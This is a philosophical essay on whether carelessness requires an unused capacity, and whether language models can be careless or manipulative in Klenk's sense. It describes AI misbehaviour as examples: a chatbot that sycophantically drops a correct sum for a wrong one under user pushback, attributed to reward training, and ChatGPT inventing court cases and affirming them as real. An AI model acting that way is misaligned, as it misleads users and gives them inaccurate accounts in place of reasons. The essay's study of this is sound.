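# Carelessness, Unused Capacities and Whether Language Models Can Track Reasons

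## What carelessness about reasons means and why capacity matters

Carelessness ordinarily means failing to attend to something that bears on what one is doing. Philosophers who study manipulation have extended the word, along with "negligence" and "indifference", to cover ways of influencing other people. Some of them now ask whether such words apply to large language models, the programs that write the replies in chatbots such as ChatGPT. The answer is unclear because calling someone careless seems to imply that they could have taken more care, and it is hard to say whether a language model could have.

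Which of these three is careless? The first is a driver who has noticed for a week that the van's brakes feel soft, means to check them before a trip through the mountains, and forgets. The second is a two-year-old who runs into the road after a ball as a car approaches. The third is a chatbot that correctly answers 408 when a user asks for 17 times 24, then apologises and offers 418 when the user replies only "you're wrong".

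Most people would readily call the driver careless. Hardly anyone would say the same of the toddler, who cannot yet understand what a moving car does to a body. The chatbot is harder to classify. Its failure looks like the driver's, because it had produced the right answer a moment earlier. But it may be closer to the toddler's if nothing in the system can weigh the arithmetic against a complaint.

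### Reasons and responding to them

A reason here is a consideration that counts in favour of a belief or an action. The softness of the brakes counts in favour of checking them. The facts that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68 count in favour of believing that 17 times 24 is 408. Many philosophers doubt that anyone can define the notion further, since attempts to explain "counts in favour of" tend to lead back to the idea of a reason. Reasons in this sense differ from causes. A bad night's sleep may explain why the driver forgot the brakes, but it doesn't count in favour of forgetting them. A reason can also exist without anyone noticing it, so there is a reason for the toddler to stop at the kerb even if the toddler doesn't recognise it.

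Reasons also vary in strength. The words "you're wrong" ought to lower one's confidence when a specialist says them about a difficult question, but they are a very weak reason to doubt a sum that anyone can redo in ten seconds.

A person or system responds to reasons when it believes or acts as it does because of them, and so would have believed or acted differently had they been different. This second condition distinguishes a response from a coincidence. A program that printed "408" whatever the question would be right about 17 times 24, but its answer would not depend on the arithmetic. The same distinction appears in the dispute over whether AI systems could be moral agents, in which *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two camps. On the accommodating view, a system with a sufficiently complex functional organisation could have the rationality and normative judgment that moral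 agency requires. Sceptics reply that current systems lack consciousness, moral understanding or intentionality, or that they can act in accordance with reasons but not for them.

Responding to reasons takes two abilities, which philosophers of responsibility usually distinguish. Receptivity is the ability to recognise reasons and how strong they are. Reactivity is the ability to believe or act in line with the reasons one has recognised. The distinction comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that an agent is morally responsible only if suitably receptive and reactive to reasons for action. Someone with a washing compulsion may see that there is no reason to wash again but do it anyway, because their reactivity is damaged even though their receptivity is intact. The toddler lacks receptivity, while the driver has both abilities but used neither on the morning of the trip.

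The chatbot's failure could have either of two causes, which look the same in its output. The model may be unable to tell that a bare contradiction is weaker than a correct calculation, or something in it may register the difference but be overridden by a strong tendency to agree with users.

Coates and Swenson (2012) extended Fischer and Ravizza's account by arguing that responsibility comes in degrees, depending on how well an agent can recognise and react to reasons. A ten-year-old is better at this than a toddler and worse than most adults. It is therefore more useful to ask how well a system can respond to reasons than simply whether it can. In *Rationality and Reflection*, Hofmann takes rationality to be the capacity to respond properly to reasons. He discusses a stricter, traditional view, which he associates with John McDowell, that this capacity requires the ability to reflect on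 whether one's own attitudes are justified. If that view is right, a system could consistently sort good arguments from bad ones and still lack this capacity.

### How a language model comes to give the answers it gives

Developers make a language model in two broad stages. In the first, text prediction, they run a very large neural network over an enormous body of writing and adjust its internal numbers (weights) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, a word or part of one. In the second, post-training, they shape how the model behaves, often by rewarding preferred answers. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) describes the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several of the model's outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings and gives any text a single score. The developers then adjust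 the language model so that its outputs score higher.

Sarma emphasizes that the reward is a single number. It has to combine accuracy, politeness, brevity and safety, so an answer can make up for lost accuracy by being more polite. This suggests a simple possible explanation for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. If the people ranking answers even slightly prefer a gracious concession to a correct refusal to concede, the reward model will learn that preference and the language model will learn to concede.

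The same process can also make a model more truthful, because people prefer true answers too. The philosopher Michael Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, notes that when Ouyang and colleagues first trained a model on human rankings, its output was more truthful than that of GPT-3, an earlier model trained without them. Whether a post-trained model follows reasons or follows its user therefore depends on what the rankings rewarded and what the network learned from them, not on the training method alone.

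Sarma gives a costly example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were. Anyone would call a junior lawyer careless for doing what ChatGPT did. Sarma argues that the error belonged to the lawyers, who treated an instrument as a witness, and that neither "careless" nor any similar word suits the program, because it neither malfunctioned nor lied.

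### Klenk's account of careless influence

The carelessness discussed so far is about the reasons for one's own beliefs and actions. Klenk's work is about carelessness with other people's reasons, and it is the main source of the idea that a machine could influence us carelessly.

Klenk began from a disagreement about manipulation. A popular view, which Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum have defended for online technology, is that manipulation is hidden influence. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, published in 2021, answers with cases in which nothing is hidden. One of them, from Anne Barnhill, has a father telling his daughter over a whole weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. She can see exactly what he is doing. What makes it manipulation, on Klenk's proposal, is something the father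 leaves out. Someone, M, acts manipulatively towards a person, S, if and only if two conditions hold:

(a) M aims for S to do, think or feel something by means of some method; and

(b) M disregards whether that method reveals to S whatever reasons there may be for S to do, think or feel it.

Klenk's typical manipulator wants you to do something and picks a method that they would have picked even if it had shown you none of your reasons for doing it. They need not think this consciously. The carelessness is only about whether the method shows you your reasons, so a car dealer may sincerely care whether you have good reason to buy the car and still manipulate you, if the dealer chose the sales pitch only because it was likely to get you to buy.

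This account depends on what it means to reveal a reason. Klenk explains in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that a method reveals reasons to a person when it makes her more likely to act, think or feel as those reasons support, because she recognises them. Argument can do this, but so can a picture or a show of feeling. For example, a driver who has vaguely noticed for a week that the brakes feel wrong may recognise how serious the problem is only when a passenger is visibly alarmed by it.

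Klenk argues that a person can manipulate others even with good arguments. In Klenk's example, a politician finds that voters care about the environment, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins office, though she doesn't care about the environment herself. Her arguments show the voters real reasons, but Klenk still counts her as a manipulator because she chose the arguments for their effect and would have dropped them for anything that worked better. This verdict is contestable, since the voters seem to have been given all the reasons they were owed. Klenk's test depends on what explains the choice of message, so applying it to a chatbot requires evidence from beyond the transcript.

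On Klenk's account, parents often manipulate small children. They choose whatever gets the child to act, because the child does not yet grasp reasons well enough for anything else to work. A mother who holds up a biscuit to get her two-year-old out of the road is careless in Klenk's technical sense, even though she is looking after her child as well as anyone could. Klenk accepts that this makes her manipulative, but suspects that such manipulation is often permissible and uses "manipulative" as a description that leaves open whether an act is wrong.

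The word "careless" fits cases like these poorly, and Klenk has since given it up. *Interpersonal Manipulation* and Klenk (2022), *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, both use "negligent" as their main term. The 2022 paper's example is Iago, who plots against Othello with great cleverness and deliberation and is negligent only about Othello's reasons. By 2024 Klenk had settled on "indifference". *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) explains that "carelessness" too often suggested laziness, when many manipulators plan with great care and are indifferent only to whether they are showing anyone a reason.

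That explanation is about planning, but the change of word also matters for capacities. "Careless" and "negligent" are normally complaints about someone who fell short of what they could have done. "Indifferent" implies this less, since even the weather can be called indifferent. The definition changed too. In the 2024 version, manipulation is influence that aims to be effective and is not explained by the aim of revealing reasons. Klenk allows that these aims may be functions with no mind behind them, such as the function of a video site's "watch next" button. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its revision of March 2026, presents the view as requiring a certain mindset from the manipulator. That description fits the 2021 wording, with its talk of disregarding and not caring, but not the functional version.

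### The argument from capacity

The question about the chatbot can now take the form of a short argument.

(1) Carelessness about reasons requires a capacity to respond to reasons that goes unused.

(2) A given model has, or lacks, that capacity.

(3) So it can, or cannot, be careless.

The contrast between the driver and the toddler is the most natural support for the opening premise, and the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz each tied negligence to a person's capacities in a comparable way. If a model lacks the capacity, it cannot be careless, however bad its answers are. Showing that it has the capacity would not be enough to establish carelessness, because one would also have to show that the model could have used the capacity on that occasion and did not.

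Sarma in effect takes the negative position, that systems trained on human feedback have no capacity for being governed by norms, including the norm against asserting things without evidence. Sarma holds that a thing entirely without this capacity is an instrument and so cannot even be a defective agent. The argument that these systems lack the capacity rests on the claim that maximising an objective determines every internal step they take. That claim is doubtful as it stands, because the reward shapes the model during training, and a finished model answering a user does not ordinarily calculate any reward. Finding out what sort of processing the training left behind, and whether any of it amounts to recognising a reason, requires examining models.

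Sarma also treats the distinction between agents and instruments as all or nothing, with degrees only among agents. Coates and Swenson's graded account seems better here. A model might respond well to reasons in arithmetic but badly in ethics, or respond well only until somebody contradicts it. The second premise would then need to be restated for each kind of reason and situation.

One can also reject the premise that carelessness needs an unused capacity at all. There are three positions to choose from:

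- On the capacity reading, one is careless about reasons only if one could have responded to them and did not.
- On the absence reading, one is careless about reasons whenever reasons do not guide what one does, whether or not they could have.
- On the function reading, a system is indifferent to reasons when its means of influence do not have the function of revealing them.

The driver is careless on both the capacity and the absence readings. The toddler is careless only on the absence reading, which many will take as an objection to that reading. The function reading does not apply to either of them, since neither is trying to influence anybody. It does apply to the chatbot's apology. On this reading, if the apology is there because apologies please users, it is indifferent to reasons, regardless of what the model can recognise.

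Klenk's definition is compatible with both the capacity and absence readings, because "disregards" is ambiguous. A judge who disregards a piece of evidence has usually seen it and set it aside, whereas a thermostat disregards the price of gas only in the sense that the price makes no difference to it. Near the end of the 2021 paper, Klenk leans towards the second sense. He asks whether machines even have the capacity to aim at revealing reasons to people, and observes that most artificially intelligent machines could not comprehend causality, let alone the relation of being a reason for something. He concludes that there may be a principled obstacle to machines ever influencing us without manipulation. The remark about causality predates today's chatbots and needs checking against them. Klenk's inference also runs opposite to the argument above. He infers from the machine's incapacity that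 its influence is careless, whereas on the capacity reading the same incapacity would mean that the machine cannot be careless at all.

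## Why carelessness may require a capacity that goes unused

The argument that carelessness requires an unused capacity has two premises. The first is that a careless person has fallen short of a standard of care, meaning the level of attention or precaution that the situation called for. The second is that such a standard applies only to people who can meet it. If both are true, someone who lacks the ability has not fallen short of the standard, and is incapable rather than careless.

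The premise about standards is hard to do without, because not every unnoticed harm is careless. Rudy-Hiller (2022), in *A Capacitarian Account of Culpability for Negligence*, gives the example of Mary, who plugs in an office coffee maker with a hidden fault and unwittingly blacks out the building, losing important files. Nobody has a duty to inspect a coffee maker's wiring before using it. Rudy-Hiller therefore counts an act as negligent only if it unjustifiably harms or endangers someone, the agent is unaware of this, and the danger comes from the agent's unwitting breach of a duty of care. (Someone who sees the risk and goes ahead anyway is reckless.) Hart held a similar view. As Brady (1972) explains in *Punishment for Negligence*, Hart thought that when we call someone negligent, we mean both that their mind was blank and that they failed to take the care a reasonable person would have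 taken.

The premise about ability is harder to establish. It usually rests on the principle that "ought" implies "can", so if the driver ought to have checked the brakes, she could have. But she forgot, and it isn't obvious in what sense someone who forgot something could have remembered it.

### Hart on normal capacities and fair opportunity

Hart was answering lawyers who thought courts should not punish people for harm they did not foresee. They argued that a person whose mind is blank cannot help what happens, so punishing negligence means punishing without fault. Hart replied with an everyday example. Someone who has broken a vase protests that they just didn't think, another person answers that they should have thought, and most of us find that answer fair. Greenberg, in *But What Does that Say About Me?*, quotes the condition Hart drew from such cases. The people we punish must have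 had "the normal capacities, physical and mental" for doing what the law requires, and a fair opportunity to use them.

The mental capacities Hart had in mind include thinking before acting, remembering what one has to do, and telling a dangerous situation from a harmless one. Someone with these capacities could have noticed the risk and guarded against it, even if it never crossed their mind. Hart accepted that we should sometimes say "He could not have helped it", but only when there is evidence for it, such as a defective memory or a history in which repeated instruction and punishment changed nothing.

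Brady quotes Hart's example of a railway signalman who goes off to play cards and forgets the 10:15 train. If he has ordinary memory and intelligence, forgetting is no excuse. We know he could have remembered from how he has behaved before and how he has responded to being taught, which is also how we know that anyone could have done something they didn't do.

The driver with the soft brakes is like the signalman. She has remembered such things on other occasions, she had a week to act, and nothing extraordinary happened on the morning of the trip. Now suppose that she has early dementia. She notices the brakes, means to check them and forgets, exactly as before, but in the preceding months she has also missed appointments, left pans on the stove and forgotten her daughter's reminders within about an hour. On Hart's view, this history changes the judgement from "she should have thought" to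 "she could not have helped it".

Greenberg points out that the test is hard to apply because we have to decide what to hold fixed when we ask whether someone could have remembered. If we hold fixed only the driver's normal memory, she could have. If we also hold fixed her tiredness, the noise in the house and everything else about that morning, perhaps she could not, in which case nobody who forgets something could have remembered it. Any analysis of capacities therefore has to say which facts to hold fixed, and why.

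### Raz on malfunction and secure competence

Raz, Hart's student, avoided that difficulty. As Greenberg explains the theory, we are responsible for conduct that results from our powers of rational agency, meaning our powers to respond to reasons, whether those powers work properly or malfunction. Raz's example is a driver who forgets to check his brakes and runs into the car ahead. The driver's reasons do not explain the forgetting, so we can't say that his capacity to respond to reasons guided it. An intention he already had failed to come to mind, which is a typical malfunction. For Raz, the driver is responsible because the lapse was a failure of powers he has, whether or not he could have remembered at that moment.

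There are two exceptions. A person is not responsible if something such as sleep, drugs or amnesia has blocked or suspended those powers. Nor is a person responsible for failures outside their "domain of secure competence", the range of actions they have mastered and can perform easily. Remembering the brakes is within an ordinary driver's domain, but it may take the driver with dementia enormous effort, and if it does, it is no longer within her domain.

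Raz also thought that being held responsible for lapses is good for us. Our self-respect depends partly on being competent, and we affirm that we are people who normally remember when we accept responsibility for forgetting something. When the family of the driver with dementia stops telling her that she should have remembered, they mean it kindly, but they have also stopped relying on her, and she might well notice.

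It is less clear where secure competence ends. Vargas (2014), in *Razian Responsibility*, calls the notion suggestive but unclear, and asks whether we should judge competence from the person's own point of view or from outside. The choice matters for a driver with undiagnosed dementia, who trusts her memory as she always has, though her daughter no longer does. The daughter's view seems the better guide here, since the driver's ignorance of her illness should hardly make her more responsible.

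Someone can also be securely competent and still fail sometimes. *Nobody's Perfect*, a 2019 paper on the same puzzle, describes negligence as an unwitting failure to meet a standard within one's competency, and adds that some failure is unavoidable because human agency is fallible. A driver who remembers such things 98 times in 100 is surely competent, and she could have avoided any particular lapse, though not all of them.

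Rudy-Hiller objects to Raz with the case of someone whose memory fails because of a stroke. This is a malfunction of a rational power, yet nobody would hold the person responsible. Raz could answer that the stroke blocked the power, but he would then have to say how a blocked power differs from one that malfunctions, and Greenberg admits that the account leaves this unclear. Rudy-Hiller prefers to build a theory of control from Hart's two conditions, ability and fair opportunity.

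### Whether blame needs awareness or choice

That theory is a response to philosophers whom Rudy-Hiller calls volitionalists, including Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy. They hold that a person is to blame for an unwitting wrong only if it results from a wrong they did knowingly. A drunk driver may not see the car he hits, but he is still to blame if he chose to get drunk. The driver who forgot her brakes made no such choice. She forgot to check them because she hadn't written herself a note, and she hadn't written one because it never occurred to her that she would need it. Volitionalists conclude that she is not to blame unless she knowingly took a risk at some earlier point. Many ordinary lapses don't result from a knowing wrong, so if volitionalists are right, much everyday blame is mistaken.

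Rudy-Hiller replies that having control is different from exercising it. On this account, a person directly controls whether something happens if and only if they have

(a) the cognitive and executive abilities needed to bring it about; and

(b) a fair opportunity to exercise those abilities.

A goalkeeper who lets in an easy shot had control in this sense but didn't exercise it. Rudy-Hiller's main example is Jim, who forgets his car's annual inspection and drives for weeks on poor brakes. Jim remembers tax day and his dental appointments, so he was able to remember the inspection. He regularly foresees the consequences of what he does, he can see why bad brakes matter to other people, and he was able to take the car in. He was not overwhelmed by grief or recovering from an aneurysm. He is therefore directly to blame for missing the inspection, and derivatively to blame for driving the car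 afterwards. His blame doesn't have to be traced to a choice he made before the missed inspection, because he had control over missing it.

If Jim had early dementia, he would lack the ability to remember, or have much less of it. For Rudy-Hiller, fair opportunity and blame both come in degrees. If ability does too, as Coates and Swenson argue, a driver with early dementia may be less to blame than she once would have been, but not fully excused.

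Volitionalists can insist that control nobody exercises is not the kind that matters for blame. Rudy-Hiller admits to having no decisive argument against them and offers a practical one instead. Someone who refuses blame because they "simply forgot" in effect admits to not being fully competent, and few of us want that reputation. This is a good reason to value the practice of blaming people for lapses, but it doesn't show that anyone deserves the blame, so a volitionalist could agree that the practice is useful and still think it unjust.

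### Whether an unused capacity is enough for blame

In *Punishing the Awkward, the Stupid, the Weak, and the Selfish*, Michael Moore and Heidi Hurd (2011) examine five possible grounds for blaming negligent people, including an unused capacity to notice the risk. They conclude that each ground justifies blame in some cases, but none does so in every case we would call negligence.

Their argument against capacity, as Rudy-Hiller reports it, is about the word "could". Saying that a runner could have run a four-minute mile means that she would have done so if she had chosen to. But people can't notice a risk by choosing to notice it. So "the driver could have remembered" must mean that she would have remembered if something else about her had been different, for instance if she had been less selfish, stupid, weak-willed or clumsy. We are then blaming her for the selfishness or the stupidity,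 not for failing to use a capacity, and people do not deserve punishment just for having a bad character.

Rudy-Hiller answers that the driver could have remembered just as she was, with the memory and character she actually had, so "could" does not need an "if" of this kind. This is true because of how her memory performs across a range of similar situations. Besides, some lapses don't come from a flaw of character. The goalkeeper may be a model professional, and his teammates can still blame him for the goal.

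I find the first half of this answer more convincing than the second.

A memory has a track record, and we rely on such records whenever we say what somebody is able to do. Blame in sport is weaker evidence, because fans blame players for many things that nobody would call a moral fault.

King (2009), in *The Problem with Negligence*, raises a different objection, using a pair of cases. Nate backs out of his driveway while thinking about the day's meetings and a radio commercial, and breaks the leg of a child walking to school. Lenny gets up during a film to fetch a soda, picks his way between friends lying on the floor, and steps on someone's hand. Most people blame Nate and excuse Lenny. King can find no difference between them that bears on responsibility, so if inadvertence excuses Lenny, it also excuses Nate. Neither chose to be inattentive, neither was aware of the risk, and both had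 a general duty to take care. Nate's inattention was likely to do far more harm, but more harm cannot create responsibility where there was none.

One could reverse this argument and say that Lenny may be to blame too, since he was perfectly able to watch his feet, but so slightly that an apology settles it. King replies that someone who does good inadvertently deserves no praise and isn't even responsible for the good result. But praise and blame may differ, since plausibly we earn praise only by acting for good reasons but can earn blame by failing to act on them when we could have.

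King also demands a single explanation of responsibility for both deliberate wrongs and lapses. Rudy-Hiller explains both by the presence of capacity and opportunity, and adds that we blame deliberate wrongdoers more because they show more ill will. *Minding Negligence* argues instead that criminal negligence involves an actual mental state, not merely the absence of one that should have been there.

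Greenberg accepts that blame requires capacity but denies that capacity is enough. Greenberg builds on the legal theorist Andrew Simester, who holds that incapacity shows that a person is blameless, while capacity only makes them eligible for blame. Something else has to connect the badness of the act to the person. Marcia Baron disagrees. She thinks people who do wrong without an excuse are culpable by default, and that failing to take basic precautions they could and should have taken already counts against them.

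Greenberg tries to settle the matter with cases. In *State v. Williams*, decided in Washington State in 1971, a small child died after an infected tooth became gangrenous. His parents thought he only had a toothache. They were also afraid the authorities would take him away if they went to a doctor, a reasonable fear for a Native American family at the time. They had recognised illness and sought medical care for him before, so they seem to have had the capacity to see how ill he was. The court found them negligent, which was then enough for a manslaughter conviction, but Greenberg thinks they were not to blame.

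By contrast, Sam and Tiffany, a rich couple invented by the legal scholar Stephen Garvey, miss an equally serious illness because they are busy planning a party. We can suppose that self-absorption made the danger as hard for them to see as fear made it for the Williamses. Sam and Tiffany still look culpable, which Greenberg explains by saying they failed to notice because they didn't care enough. Blame therefore requires both a failure of one's rational powers within one's secure competence and a poor quality of will, meaning ill will or too little concern for others.

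A defender of Hart could say that fear deprived the Williamses of a fair opportunity. Greenberg replies that this only restates the verdict unless someone explains why they lacked the opportunity. Rudy-Hiller's account offers at least the start of an explanation, because it makes opportunity depend on what is known to interfere with people's attention and judgment. Fear of losing one's child plausibly interferes in this way, and it comes from the parents' situation, whereas Sam and Tiffany's self-absorption comes from themselves. That difference would separate the two couples without appealing to their concern for their children.

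It would not help with a milder case from Randolph Clarke, who imagines forgetting to buy milk on the way home because he is thinking about a philosophical problem. No fear or emergency prevents him from remembering. Clarke thinks he would be to blame and Greenberg thinks he would not, and it is hard to see what further fact could decide between them.

Some philosophers go further than Greenberg and rest blame on quality of will alone. Greenberg answers with *R v Kingston*, an English case in which a blackmailer drugged a man who then committed an indecent assault. The man argued that he would not have done it without the drug. His act expressed desires he really had, so his will was poor enough for blame on that view, but Greenberg thinks punishing him would be unjust because the drug had blocked his capacity to respond to reasons. The House of Lords nevertheless held that he was guilty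 because he had intended the act, even though he was drugged.

### Describing someone as careless and blaming them for it

These objections are all about blame. Moore and Hurd, King and Greenberg deny that an unused capacity is sufficient for blame, but one could accept everything they say and still hold that carelessness requires such a capacity. The possibility that "careless" is only a description threatens this view more directly, because the conditions for blaming someone would then not need to be conditions for calling them careless.

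King's own view depends on separating the two. He thinks that Nate and Lenny both fell below a standard of care, but that neither is responsible for the harm. He also thinks we can properly snap at either of them to watch where he is going, which reinforces the standard and may make him more careful. According to Rudy-Hiller, Clarke similarly distinguishes admonishing someone for a fault from resenting them for it. Rudy-Hiller objects that we cannot fairly blame Jim for driving on bad brakes if his forgetting the inspection deserved only admonition. The objection may be right about blame, but it gives no reason to stop calling the forgetting a fault.

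Hart, the philosopher most often cited for the capacity condition, also separated the two issues. He required capacity for punishment but not for calling someone negligent. Brady quotes two questions that Hart thought we should ask about an accused person. Did they fail to take precautions that any reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken? Could they, with the capacities they actually had, have taken those precautions? Hart wanted a yes to both before anyone was punished. But a yes to the first is enough to show that the person missed the standard, and Hart thought "negligent" means missing the standard.

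The civil law often works this way. American courts generally treat very young children as incapable of negligence, and compare older children with others of the same age, intelligence and experience. But they usually hold adults with reduced mental capacities to the ordinary adult standard, partly because fitting a standard to each defendant would be so difficult. The driver with dementia might therefore be legally negligent even if she could not have helped forgetting. In *The Innocence of Negligence*, Hurd (2016) concludes that civil liability for negligence is really a form of strict liability, or liability without fault.

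Ordinary speech applies "careless" less readily than the law does to people who could not have done better. Suppose the driver's daughter says it was careless to forget the brakes, then learns of the diagnosis a week later. She would probably take back both the word and the reproach, and say that her mother was ill. She might still agree that the van was not safe to drive and that a careful person would have checked it. We seem to call conduct careless when it falls below the usual standard, but to call a person careless only when we think they could have done better, so the capacity reading is much more plausible for persons than for conduct.

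Even when "careless" only describes conduct, it has some connection with capacity. Nobody calls the toddler's dash into the road careless, although it falls far below the standard for road users, because that standard was never meant for two-year-olds. Standards of care reflect what members of a group can normally do. A member who lacks the ability can still fall short of the standard, as the driver with dementia does, but the standard makes no sense for a group in which nobody has the ability.

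We can therefore leave open whether a chatbot can be blamed and still ask whether this one was careless when it changed 408 to 418. If the charge is against this particular model, it matters whether the model could have stood by its sum. Hart's kinds of evidence, which are what it has done on other occasions and what difference instruction makes, are available for a program as well as for a signalman. If the charge is only that the answer fell below a standard, someone has to say whose standard that is. A human tutor who gave up a correct sum so easily would be careless. The chatbot may be doing the tutor's job, but that alone does not make the tutor's standard apply to it, just as being on the same road as the driver did not make the driver's standard apply to the toddler.

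## Accounts of carelessness that require no capacity

On the absence reading, the chatbot was careless to give up its correct sum, whether or not it could have stood by that answer. This reading is easier to apply in practice, because we can often find out whether reasons make a difference to a system by changing the reasons and seeing what happens, whereas an ability the system never uses gives us much less to observe.

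Klenk has come closest to working out such a view, though for carelessness about other people's reasons.

### Klenk's two conditions

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk adds to the basic definition of careless influence two conditions about what the influencer would have done. Anyone who gets a person, S, to do x without manipulating S meets both:

(I) If a method had not revealed to S reasons for doing x, the influencer would have chosen another method.

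(II) If the influencer had chosen a method M, then M would have revealed reasons to S.

Klenk's definition makes violating either condition enough for manipulation, though Klenk later writes of violating both. Someone who has used a method that revealed no reasons has violated both conditions, since they chose it anyway. If the method did reveal reasons, they met the second condition but may still have violated the first. So if violating either condition is enough, the second adds no cases that the first doesn't already cover. If manipulation requires violating both, nobody can manipulate with a method that reveals reasons, and a politician who wins votes with good environmental arguments that mean nothing to her would not be manipulating. Klenk wants to count her as a manipulator, so whether someone manipulates has to depend on the first condition alone.

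Klenk introduced the second condition because of an imaginary case in which you can influence Mr Spock, the strictly logical character from *Star Trek*, only by sending him written proofs. A proof always reveals reasons to Spock, so you cannot violate the first condition, but Klenk thinks you could still manipulate him. The second condition doesn't help, because you cannot violate that one either.

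A system automatically violates the first condition if it cannot choose an influence on the grounds that it reveals reasons. Suppose a video site's software predicts that the driver with the soft brakes will watch a mechanic's explanation of brake failure for nine minutes and a compilation of crashes for four, so it recommends the explanation. The driver watches it, recognises how serious her problem is and books a repair. But the software compared only the predicted viewing times. If the mechanic had explained nothing and the prediction had still been nine minutes, the software would have recommended the same video.

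This verdict depends on holding the prediction fixed. If the explanation is what keeps her watching, the software might have predicted only three minutes for a video without it, and would then have recommended the crashes instead. It would have met Klenk's condition just because this viewer likes explanations. The politician would meet it in the same way, since her arguments presumably win votes only because voters see their force. She fails it only if Klenk asks what the influencer would have chosen had the method worked equally well without revealing reasons. A system that selects only for what works always fails that test, whether or not it could have selected for anything else.

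The conditions also apply to people who try to reveal reasons and fail. A teacher whose careful explanation does not help the class understand has used a method that revealed nothing, and so violates both conditions. Klenk's 2020 paper *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online* had already excluded such cases. It explains carelessness as "utter disregard for even attempting" to choose a method that reveals reasons, rather than sloppiness, negligence or failure in choosing one.

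"Disregard" is as ambiguous here as "disregards" is in the 2021 definition, but some of Klenk's other wording suggests an agent who could have attended to people's reasons. In 2021 Klenk calls the fault an "intentional lack of care". The 2020 paper compares the manipulator to someone who is carefree about their public image and makes no effort to shape it, and most such people could make the effort if they wanted to. However, violating the two conditions doesn't require this capacity, since a parking meter can violate them just as easily.

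### What a means of influence is for

The function reading avoids the problem because it depends on what a means of influence is for, not on what anyone cares about. In the 2024 article on generative AI (systems that produce text or images), Klenk applies it to recommender systems, which select what a video site or news feed shows next. The influence must have a goal, even if that goal is only a function, so accidental effects don't count. Whether the system functions manipulatively then depends on why it uses the means it does. It functions manipulatively if it shows a video because the video holds people's attention, and not to reveal reasons about whom to vote for or what to buy.

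Influence can be careless without anyone intending it to be. Klenk describes a tool that tests versions of a web page and automatically keeps whichever performs best. A shop owner who turns it on may only want to sell more, and may never look at the winning page, which makes cancelling a subscription exhausting. The page was kept because it performed best, and neither the owner nor the tool selected it for showing customers their reasons.

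For software that learns, a natural way to identify a behaviour's function is to ask why training kept it. Biologists similarly say that the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise. If post-training kept the chatbot's apology because the people ranking answers liked apologies, then by this test the apology's function is to please. But training may also have kept the habit of revising partly because revising often corrects a mistake. The habit could then have two functions, and Klenk doesn't say how to classify influence that serves both.

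The function reading applies to today's chatbots because post-training on human rankings already gives them a goal other than predicting text. Klenk thought in 2024 that applications like ChatGPT could not yet tune their output towards any such goal, and so treated manipulation by the system itself mainly as a future problem.

Klenk also compares generative AI with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. Frankfurt's bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true, whereas a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it. Klenk treats manipulation as the wider category, since one can be indifferent to people's reasons without saying anything, but thinks the comparison fits systems that turn huge amounts of data into plausible text. It fits the text better than the system, because Frankfurt had in mind people, who can usually tell true from false and have something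 to gain by ignoring the difference. Without that ability and motive, the comparison covers any words whose truth played no part in their production, including a parrot's.

### Blame for not caring enough

Philosophers who rest blame on quality of will alone also support the absence reading. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Klutzy*, Ingram applies Nomy Arpaly's version to criminal negligence. For Arpaly, good will is responsiveness to moral reasons. Suppose you would rather see a film than go to a baby shower for your friend's sister, so you tell your friend that you are swamped with work. You show a lack of good will, because the reasons against lying to a friend did not move you. Iago, who hits someone to make them suffer, shows ill will, because he is drawn to what makes the act wrong. Arpaly blames you both, but Iago more. Neither verdict depends on a special act of choice or self-control,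 so Ingram thinks the theory can explain why people are to blame for harm they never noticed they were risking.

Gunnar Björnsson describes a poor quality of will as caring less than is required. *You Just Didn't Care Enough* (Gunnemyr and Touborg, 2023) develops his idea that you are blameworthy for something if your poor quality of will explains it in the right way. If you forgot your best friend's birthday because you did not care enough, you may be blameworthy even though you didn't mean to forget. The lack of care must also concern the right thing. In one of the paper's cases, Suzy breaks an elderly couple's window to upset them, and the husband has a heart attack and dies. If she cared as she should about his life, she is to blame for breaking the window and upsetting the couple, but not for his death.

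On this view, the driver is to blame for forgetting the brakes only if she forgot because she cared too little about the people she might hurt. If she cared as much as anyone should and forgot only because she was tired, she is not to blame, even if she had every capacity that Hart and Rudy-Hiller require.

These theories also do not blame everyone who fails to be guided by reasons. In Arpaly's example, a friend with major depression does not return a borrowed book. The friend takes her promise as seriously as any decent person would, but her illness keeps her concern from showing in what she does, so she is not to blame. A failure is blameworthy only if it comes from a lack of concern. But a thermostat also lacks concern, because Arpaly understands moral concern as a kind of desire and a thermostat has no desires. The theory therefore needs some way to separate people who fail to care from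 things that were never candidates for caring. Björnsson's word "required" might do this, since nobody requires a thermostat to care, but the obvious reason is that a thermostat lacks the capacity to care.

### Whether psychopaths can be to blame

Philosophers have used the case of psychopaths to debate how far blame requires capacity. They usually discuss an idealised psychopath who is generally rational but by nature unable to see another person's pain as a reason not to cause it.

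Talbert (2021), in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, thinks that we can properly blame a psychopath who cannot recognise that his act is wrong. The psychopath still weighs considerations and acts on the result. When he hurts you during a robbery because he wants beer money, he in effect judges that your pain is no reason to stop, and this judgment can show contempt for you even though he cannot think of it in moral terms. Talbert compares him with an ordinary wrongdoer who injures you for the same sort of motive and gives no more thought to whether it is justified. Only the ordinary wrongdoer could have recognised that it was wrong, but both knew they would hurt you and did it anyway. Talbert denies that the ordinary wrongdoer's unused ability makes her the only one we may resent.

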